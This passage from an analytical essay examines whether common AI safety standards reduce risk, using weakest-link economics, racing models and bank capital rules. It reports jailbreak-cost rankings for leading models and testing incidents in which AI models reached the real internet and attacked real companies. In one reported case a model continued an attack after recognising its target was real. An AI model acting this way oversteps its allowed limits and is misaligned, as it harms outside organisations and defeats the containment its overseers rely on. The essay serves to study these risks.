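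Developers A and B, from the earlier example, have a 1% and a 5% chance of a serious incident each year. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or 5.95%. The table compares this with other ways the same percentages could matter.

| Situation | At least one incident | Attacker picks the weaker model | Harm per unit of use, A has 80% of use | Both companies fail |
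|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1%, B at 5% | 5.95% | 5% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| Both at 3% | 5.91% | 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
| Both at 1% | 1.99% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Both at 5% | 9.75% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

Moving both developers to 3% lowers the chance of at least one incident in a year from 5.95% to 5.91%. The expected number of incidents is unchanged, and the chance falls only because both developers are now slightly more likely to have an incident in the same year.

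For misuse, let each percentage be the chance that an attack on that model succeeds. An attacker who always picks the weaker model now succeeds 3% of the time instead of 5%, although A has become three times as easy to misuse. This is the one case in the table where moving to the middle clearly helps. A's rate could even rise to 5% without giving the attacker a better chance than before, because the attacker was already ignoring A.

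The result can reverse if harm depends on how much people use each model. If A has 80% of the use, the average harm per unit of use is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. It rises to 3% when both developers move to the middle, because the safer model had most of the use. If B had 80% of the use instead, the average would fall from 4.2% to 3%. In this example, moving to the middle lowers the average only when the less safe developer has more than half of the use.

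The last column is closer to the best-shot rule. Suppose both companies screen their customers for signs of a planned attack, a plotter uses both services, and a warning from either company is enough for the police. If A misses 1% of plotters and B misses 5%, both miss the plotter 0.05% of the time. At 3% each, this rises to 0.09%. A's very good screening provided most of the protection, and its decline outweighs B's improvement.

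Raising B to A's level lowers the risk in every column. Helping the worst developer catch up is therefore a good idea however the risks combine, provided that the improvement is real and no other developer changes. The combination rule matters when improving safety at one company reduces it at another, for instance because a regulator has a fixed number of inspectors or good safety engineers are scarce.

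Hirshleifer also showed that people's voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong experimental support for this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The reason is that someone who neglects a link in the chain loses the chain's protection along with everyone else, whereas when a single winning effort is enough, each person can hope that someone else will make it.

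This offers little reassurance, because the theory concerns people who all depend on the shared result. A developer whose model helps a criminal bears only a small part of the harm and keeps whatever it saved on safeguards. Under the weakest-link rule, A also has no reason to be safer than B if A cares only about how often attackers succeed somewhere.

### Attackers who can choose their model

A malicious user can switch from a well-guarded model to a poorly guarded one. This attacker substitution is the main reason to treat misuse as a weakest-link problem and the strongest argument for equalising safety scores. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, shows how much an attacker could gain by switching.

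FAR.AI attacked four leading models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak". It defined this as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4.5 | $58 | 448 |
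| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 249 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,200 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,200 | 0 |

The Grok figure is for an attack that worked in every domain, but the cost for hacking alone was $24. The figures for the two strongest models are lower bounds because FAR.AI's search ended without finding anything.

An attacker who can reach all four models and needs only one pays the lowest price in the table, $58. If OpenAI and Anthropic made their safeguards a hundred times as expensive to break, the average price would rise enormously, but this attacker would still pay $58. If xAI alone matched the leaders, the attacker would move to Gemini and pay $278. The price would pass $14,200 only if both xAI and Google caught up. If all four models instead cost $5,000 to break, the attacker would pay about 86 times as much as now, even though the leaders' safeguards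 would be much weaker than they are today.

That last comparison is the best argument for moving developers towards the middle, but it depends on the attacker knowing which model is weakest. If A fails to stop 1% of attempts and B fails to stop 5%, an attacker who splits ten independent attempts evenly between them has about a 26% chance of at least one success. An attacker who directs all ten at B has about a 40% chance. If both models fail to stop 3%, the chance is about 26% however the attacker divides the attempts. Moving both models to the middle therefore removes the advantage of knowing which is weaker, but barely changes the risk from an attacker who splits attempts evenly. A public ranking shows attackers, as well as customers, which model is weaker. FAR.AI gave the companies its findings before publication and withheld operational details, which limits this problem but doesn't remove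 it.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists the kinds of attack a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI intends this as a minimum and does not recommend that developers all have the same middling score. At least one developer already uses each defence the standard calls for, so a company that falls short cannot say the technology does not exist. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need the most testing.

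The floor is deliberately low. Its first version leaves out more complex attacks, and FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure. The cost estimates assume an attacker with little skill, but for some models, expert guidance multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. A cost of $14,200 is a serious obstacle for a lone teenager but not for a well-funded criminal group, so a floor at the leaders' current level would stop only some attackers.

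It is also uncertain how many attackers would switch models, and this greatly affects how much one developer's improvement helps. If B's new safeguards stop 100 attackers who would have succeeded, and 90 of them succeed with another model instead, the improvement prevents 10 successful attacks. If only 20 do, it prevents 80. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, but allows that they may give up, settle for something less harmful or attract the attention of security staff first. It measured the differences between models, which make switching worthwhile, but not how often people switch.

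Economists have a less extreme version of the weakest-link rule that may fit better. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses "weaker-link" situations, in which the weakest contribution matters most but the others still count. Hirshleifer's rule is the limiting case. Some attackers will use whichever model they already pay for, so A's safeguards prevent some harm even while B's are poor.

The weakest link is the most easily broken model among those capable enough to help with the harm in question, and that group grows as models improve. FAR.AI did not test how useful the models' answers would be to a real criminal, so its results do not show which models belong in the group. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models or to decide how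 they should strengthen as capabilities increase. A floor adequate for this year's models could therefore be too low for next year's, even if every developer still meets it.

### Models that a floor does not reach

Even if every company selling access to a closed model meets the floor, an attacker can still download an open-weight model and run it privately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards on such models are much easier to remove, because a malicious user can retrain the model or delete the parts that block harmful uses. Many users lack the skill or motive to do this, but highly motivated attackers are a concern.

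Open-weight developers cannot count on separate filters either, because an attacker can leave them out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that these developers must rely on protections built into the model itself, and that current off-the-shelf protections typically fail against the range of changes a user could make. Under the framework, developers should assess the many versions other people might create, since the version they tested may not be the one that causes harm.

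So a floor for closed models lowers the risk of a particular harm only while open models are less able to assist with it. That can still help a lot, particularly if closed models reach a dangerous capability first and the delay gives hospitals or software companies time to prepare. But the benefit is temporary and may not last long. Developers of closed models report that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) infers that open-weight models could soon cross them.

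The two groups' risks are also connected. According to the International AI Safety Report, attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. This could make the closed models easier to attack, even for someone who never uses the open model to do harm.

Extending the same floor to open-weight developers would require a different test, because a refusal rate measured on the original model is weak evidence of how a version behaves once someone has removed the refusals. A meaningful floor would have to cover how the model behaves after determined people have tried to alter it, and with present techniques many capable models might fail. The regulator would then be deciding whether anyone may release such models at all, a much larger question than how to equalise scores. Open weights also have benefits, including more open research and testing.

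### When developers fail together

The calculations so far mostly treat incidents at A and B as independent. Equalising can make them less independent, because the easiest way to bring companies to the same standard is to give them the same test, defences or evaluator.

Suppose companies A and B both have models with the same dangerous flaw, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. If the companies use independent tests, both miss the flaw 1% of the time. If they share one test, both miss it 10% of the time. Each company has a 10% chance of missing the flaw in either case, so neither could see the difference in its own results.

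| Outcome | Independent tests | One shared test | Each company takes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies miss the flaw | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| At least one company misses it | 19% | 10% | 1% |

Shared tests do better in the second row, though people who object to them usually have the first row in mind. The chance that at least one of the two companies still has the flaw is 19% with independent tests and 10% with a shared one, and an attacker needs only one flawed system. With nine companies, as in the AI Safety Index, the chance rises to about 61% with independent tests but stays at 10% with a shared one. If misuse follows the weakest-link rule, a shared test is therefore safer than separate tests of the same quality.

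Simultaneous failure is worse when people depend on one developer to make up for another's mistakes. A bank might use A's model to check the work of B's, or a hospital might switch to A's service when B withdraws its own for repairs. If both have the same flaw, the check finds nothing and the replacement is no better. A fault in every leading model at once could also overwhelm the people who have to deal with it, so that ten incidents in a week do more damage than ten spread over a year. (Shared capital rules raise a similar worry in banking.)

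Real tests fall somewhere between independent and identical. If r is the correlation between their misses, and each has a chance p of missing a flaw, the chance that both do is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 10% and r at 0.5, this gives 5.5%, more than half the figure for a single shared test. Tests from different organisations could easily be this correlated if their designers copied the same public list of attacks or used the same language model as a judge, so counting evaluators is not enough to tell how independent they are.

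The results in the table are best when every company takes both tests. Giving every company the same two good tests works better than giving each company a separate one, though it requires twice as much testing. The danger in a common standard comes from relying on a single test to check it.

### Four developers and one evaluator

In 2026 a fault at a single evaluator affected four developers. The company, Irregular, tests how well unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks. During its tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

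The models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their models had been told they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one scenario its engineers had also invented a company whose name happened to match a real website. In a small number of runs, models mistook the real company for part of the exercise and attacked it.

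Meta announced its case in early August. It blamed Irregular's configuration and said its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google's case became public in September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that in May a Gemini model got into the service of the company with the matching name and, in other runs, into two other companies' services. Google said the model stopped each time after identifying the systems as real.

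Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that these announcements described largely one problem at one supplier, and Irregular says the same. Someone counting incidents might have recorded four separate failures of control. A fault that reaches every client of an evaluator is poor evidence that any of those clients is careless, except perhaps in how it checked the evaluator.

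"One issue" is a slight simplification. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's three breaches occurred in three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. All three involved the unintended internet connection. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that Irregular did not disclose the total number of incidents, so the size of the shared failure is still unclear.

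The developers' models also behaved differently once they were on the internet. Opus 4.7, the oldest Anthropic model in the incidents, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, and the account of Gemini comes from Google itself. Still, the shared fault explains why the models could reach real companies, but it does not explain everything they did there.

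The fault was hard to notice. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. A company that read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an affected one. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but nobody found the problem until late July.

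This was a failure to contain models during a test, which is different from a test that overlooks a flaw in a model. But it spread across developers as the calculation for a shared test would suggest. If each developer had used its own evaluator, with the same chance of a bad configuration, the expected number of affected developers would have been the same, but all four would have been very unlikely to have the problem at once.

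Separate evaluators would not have prevented every escape that summer. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* says the incidents had less in common than it first appears, because several did not involve Irregular. One of these was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models in that attack got around the controls meant to isolate them. Irregular's machines, by contrast, had been connected by mistake.

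A case at the UK's AI Security Institute shows another way developers' failures can become linked. The institute had deliberately given models internet access for a hacking test but had not told them how they could use it. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model from another developer. In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that the other developer's agent had left exposed on the internet. One company's failure had made another's possible, a link that calculations leave out when they assume incidents are independent.

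### How a shared evaluator spreads repairs

Defenders of common standards can reply that the same connections that spread a fault also spread its repair. In the Irregular case, one company's review led within days to a change that protected all of Irregular's clients. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It found its incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular as saying it had told all the relevant developers by the end of the month. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular then cut off internet access for every model it tests.

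The benefit of sharing an evaluator depends on how many developers are looking for faults. For example, four developers might each have a 20% chance per month of noticing a fault in their tests. If each has its own evaluator with its own fault, each takes an average of five months to find it, so their total exposure is 20 developer-months. If they share one evaluator with one fault, and the first to notice it tells the others, the average wait is about 1.7 months and the total exposure is about 7 developer-months. Sharing cuts the exposure by roughly two-thirds, although all four are exposed to the same fault at once.

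The advantage disappears if the developers rely on one another to check for the fault. If only one of the four checks, the shared fault again lasts five months on average and affects all four at the same time, for a total of 20 company-months. The real fault lasted about three months, and Anthropic searched for it only because of an unrelated incident at a competitor. Without that incident, the fault could have lasted much longer.

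Repairs also spread only if people report what they find. Google did not think its case required public disclosure, and the public learned of it seven weeks after Anthropic's. Irregular had already warned the developers privately by then, so the delay mattered more to outsiders trying to judge the companies than to the repair. Even private reporting can be unreliable when independent researchers discover the weakness. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing their findings. A researcher who breaks A's model may have no good way to warn B, even if both companies meet the same standard and use the same defence.

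Contracts can fix some of this. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that clients be able to find out, months later, whether their tests ran on a configuration that proved faulty. Irregular plans a paper on safe testing practices, and OpenAI has agreed to contribute. Common practices could prevent a repeat at other evaluators, but a mistake in the shared guidance would reach more companies than Irregular's mistake did.

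Using several evaluators is the obvious protection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Together they will cover more dangers than one evaluator could. But unless at least two of them examine the same danger by different methods, each can still miss something that nobody else is checking.

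## What competition does once a common standard exists

A shared test or minimum standard also changes what companies gain by being careful. Care can take substantial resources. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without it could do roughly a fifth more work with the same chips.

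Some people expect a common minimum standard to remove this penalty. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make this argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. Some also hope that public comparison will start a "race to the top". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a company can push its rivals to copy good safety practices by adopting them first. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, makes a similar case for public rankings.

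Others expect that once scores are equal, developers will compete on capability and speed, and the leading developer will have no reason to exceed the common standard. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

Both expectations can be right about different parts of the same company's behaviour. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to delay a release by a month for more safety testing. Each values its own extra testing at 5. A company that delays alone loses 10 in sales, while one that releases alone gains 8. If both delay, each loses 2. The table shows A's total payoff.

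| | B releases now | B delays |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | 0 | 8 |
| A delays | −5 | 3 |

A does better by releasing now, whether or not B delays, and B faces the same choice. So both release now and get 0, although each would get 3 if both delayed. A rule that makes both wait a month leaves both better off. But if a second month would have the same costs and benefits, neither will wait longer than the rule requires.

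A ranking could change this if customers rewarded the longer delay with extra sales worth more than 5. To do that, they would need to see which companies had done more than the minimum, which a pass-or-fail certificate doesn't show.

There is some evidence of a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first one in 2023. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says the institute's survey is affecting discussions inside the companies, most of which now answer it. However, he has an interest in believing this, and only Meta's overall score rose between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index.

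### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the effect of rivalry between several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

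A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must reduce its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will stay behind as long as

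s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), it chooses 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4. A close race is more dangerous because the leader can take fewer precautions.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses c/(ne − e + 1), again up to 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

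| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also conclude, to their surprise, that information increases it. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Once teams know their own capability, also knowing their rivals' adds no risk here, but it does when capability matters more. If μ is 2, two teams with full enmity have a 33% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and a 42% chance when each knows both capabilities.

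The model has no floor, but adding one is simple. If no team may choose a safety level below f, a rival cannot undercut a leader who chooses f + Δ. For two teams with full enmity that know each other's capabilities, a floor of 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to about 21%, compared with 50% if the leader stopped at the floor. The leader exceeds the floor by as much as its lead allows because a disaster would hurt it too. A leader that didn't care about the harm would lack this reason to exceed the floor.

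This result depends on the floor applying to safety itself. If the standard requires paperwork that delays every team equally without making any of them safer, the lead is unchanged and the chance of disaster stays at 67%.

The model assumes a single race with one winner. Real AI companies release products repeatedly, and one that causes an accident may lose customers to a safer competitor. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, for example by stopping an agent from deleting files. The model's percentages are therefore useless as forecasts, but its explanation of why a small lead discourages caution doesn't depend on them.

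### Risk compensation

Even without a rival, people who feel better protected may take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument about cars in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths in the United States would have been 20% higher without compulsory safety devices such as seat belts. Peltzman argued that these studies left out how drivers respond, since a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to drive slowly. He estimated that riskier driving had cancelled out nearly all of the benefit. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

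Later research supports a weaker version of the claim that people cancel out safety improvements by taking more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat belt laws across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that professional racing drivers did drive more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel out the protection. Racing drivers may be the better comparison for AI companies, since both gain a great deal by finishing first.

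The effect on total risk depends on the size of the response. Suppose a new standard halves the chance that any one of B's agent tasks causes a serious incident. If B then gives its agents 50% more tasks, its expected number of incidents still falls by 25%. B would have to double the number of tasks to bring expected incidents back to their old level. B would keep the profits from the extra tasks while other people bore much of the risk, as pedestrians did in Peltzman's study.

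Nobody seems to have measured this response among AI developers, but OpenAI's proposal would deliberately allow something like it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would adjust those limits as confidence in safety techniques grows. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, because more capable models bring benefits as well as dangers. But if the confidence rests on a score that developers have learned to raise without making their models safer, the higher limit adds danger.

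### Pledges that depend on competitors

The summer 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and that some now made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute concludes that this "incentivizes a collective race to the bottom". Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. That could affect how harshly they judge the changes, but anyone can check the companies' policies.

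In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One of the index's reviewers says Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and argues that the retreat has undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

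Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, since in its model a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But the pledge now gives the least protection in a close race, when the model predicts the greatest danger. Each company can also cite the others as its reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause.

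OpenAI added its own condition in April 2025, writing that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that this line drew criticism. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

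The clause makes most sense for misuse, because attackers can switch from A's model to B's. But A's strict safeguards still stop attackers who don't switch. Suppose 800 attackers use B, which lets 5% through, and 200 use A, which lets 1% through. In total, 42 attackers succeed. If A relaxes its safeguards to let 4% through, it still stops a larger share than B, but the total rises to 48.

The argument is weaker for accidents, which add up across companies. If A's yearly chance of a serious incident rises from 1% to 4% while B's stays at 5%, the expected total rises from six incidents per hundred years to nine. It is unclear whether OpenAI would call either increase meaningful. None of the published conditions requires it to restore its safeguards if the other developer improves, so a temporary lapse at one company could lower the standard at another for much longer. If every developer adopted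 the same clause, the others could end up only slightly more careful than the worst one.

OpenAI's clause came ten months before Anthropic's new policy, so Anthropic's retreat cannot have caused it. More likely, both companies were responding to similar competition. OpenAI may change the clause, since Constantin reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

A pledge that depends on competitors can also encourage caution if each company promises to pause when the others do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint slowdown. But the Future of Life Institute notes that their proposals require well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under identical terms that others can verify. No company has committed to go first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause. If five companies each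 had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agreed would be only 33%.

Despite competition, companies have slowed down for short periods without such an agreement. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in the autumn of 2026. It says it did so at a competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

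### Agreeing on what to limit

A common limit needs a measure that means the same thing at every company. OpenAI proposes to base its capability limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 1,000-word passage, but one splits it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 20 per piece, the second has about 7.4, so a limit of 10 would stop only one of them even though they predict the passage equally well.

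Companies could correct for this by measuring predictions per character of an agreed text, but perplexity would still miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki concedes. A company close to the limit could work on those techniques instead and build a more capable model without improving its perplexity. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

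Even with a good measure, OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Under its second principle, a company would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, OpenAI suggests focusing on whether people can monitor what the model does, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

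### The White House Accord

The most developed attempt at a common standard so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

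The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met representatives of the signatories on 3 December and set dates for several of these layers.

| Commitment | Date agreed in December | Left open |
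|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How well the controls must work |
| An internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies and which tests to use |
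| An independent board committee to oversee the controls | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What follows if a company has not complied |

Under the Accord, the companies would all have these arrangements, but their models could still differ in how safe they are. The "minimum internal standards" due in January might set a level that all six must reach, but the White House's wording would also allow each company to write its own standards.

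The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies know their systems better than any official does and can revise a rule quickly when it fails, but they also have an interest in choosing a minimum that none of them will find expensive. The Accord says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

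Competition could still bring real improvements. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and that xAI lacked any audit or oversight body. An auditor who finds a serious fault and a committee that insists on fixing it would reduce the risk at any of these companies.

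But the Accord does little about the costs that led companies to weaken their pledges. A team, an auditor and a few board meetings cost very little compared with a fifth of a company's computing or a delayed release. None of the four commitments requires a company to postpone a model, so any company that does will still lose ground to competitors that don't.

The Accord also leaves out some of the developers with the weakest records. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed it, through their own or a parent company's leaders, and all five already had published safety frameworks. The other four, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, did not sign and had no published framework. If the signatories agree on a demanding minimum in January, these four could still compete without meeting it. OpenAI's competitor clause, if it survives the rewrite, would let OpenAI cite that as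 a reason to relax its own requirements.

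## Other industries in which the target was met and the harm remained

Common standards for AI developers are too new for anyone to know what they will achieve. Banks, carmakers, schools and refineries have worked under common measures for decades, and in all four industries the official numbers have sometimes looked good while much of the harm continued.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus its debts. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 4% of their value. Banks often prefer to hold less capital because they can then lend more for every dollar their owners put in, so a country with lax rules gives its banks an advantage over foreign rivals. The Basel Accord of 1988 set the first minimum for all internationally active banks. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment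 Programme (RCAP)* (2013) still lists a level playing field among the aims of the rules.

The accord did not count all assets equally. Regulators gave each type of asset a risk weight, from 0% for the safest to 100%, and compared a bank's capital with the weighted total:

capital ratio = capital / (sum of each asset × its risk weight)

At first there were only five risk weights. To make the capital ratio follow risk more closely, regulators later let large banks calculate weights with their own models, and encouraged this by setting rules under which those banks would need less capital. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) reports that the number of calculations behind a large bank's ratio rose from single figures to several million in a generation.

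Banks with equal ratios could therefore differ greatly. Suppose two banks each have $4 billion of capital and $50 billion of risk-weighted assets, so both report a ratio of 8%. One has $100 billion of assets with an average weight of 50%, and the other has $250 billion with an average weight of 20%. The second bank becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 1.6% of their value. The equal ratios are justified if those assets are that much safer, but if the bank's model underestimates their risk, the bank is much weaker than its ratio implies.

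Haldane and Madouros, who worked at the Bank of England, checked how well the risk-weighted ratio had predicted bank failure in the 2008 financial crisis. In their sample of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, 37 later collapsed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 banks were not significantly different from those of the survivors. Their leverage ratios, which divide capital by unweighted total assets, were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference.

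The result reversed among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for small banks because their assets are simpler, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American regulators were already enforcing one. An unweighted limit treats a government bond and a risky loan alike, so a bank at its limit can earn more by choosing the risky loan. If the second explanation is right, each ratio worked best where banks had less reason or less opportunity to manipulate it.

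Other researchers mostly support the finding for large banks. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was a better predictor than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones. Aikman et al. found that simple indicators often outperformed complex ones for large banks in several countries. But in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor under some conditions.

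In its 2013 study, the Basel Committee measured how much the banks' own models differed by asking 32 large banks to assess the same loans to governments, companies and other banks. It then estimated how much each bank's assessments would change a capital ratio of 10%. The ratio moved by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, but by as much as two points in either direction for a few. Two banks with the same loans and the same capital could therefore report ratios of 8% and 12%.

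The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky each one was. The Committee thinks one reason may be that such borrowers rarely default, which leaves little data to estimate the risk. Data for modelling catastrophic AI risk are even scarcer. The Committee also found that up to three quarters of the overall variation in risk weights for loans came from real differences between banks' assets, which the rules intended the weights to reflect.

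None of this shows that the Basel rules made banks less safe. Banks might have held even less capital without them, and the crisis had many causes. But just before the crisis, the common capital minimum for large banks did little to help regulators tell which ones were about to fail.

### Fuel use and exhaust fumes

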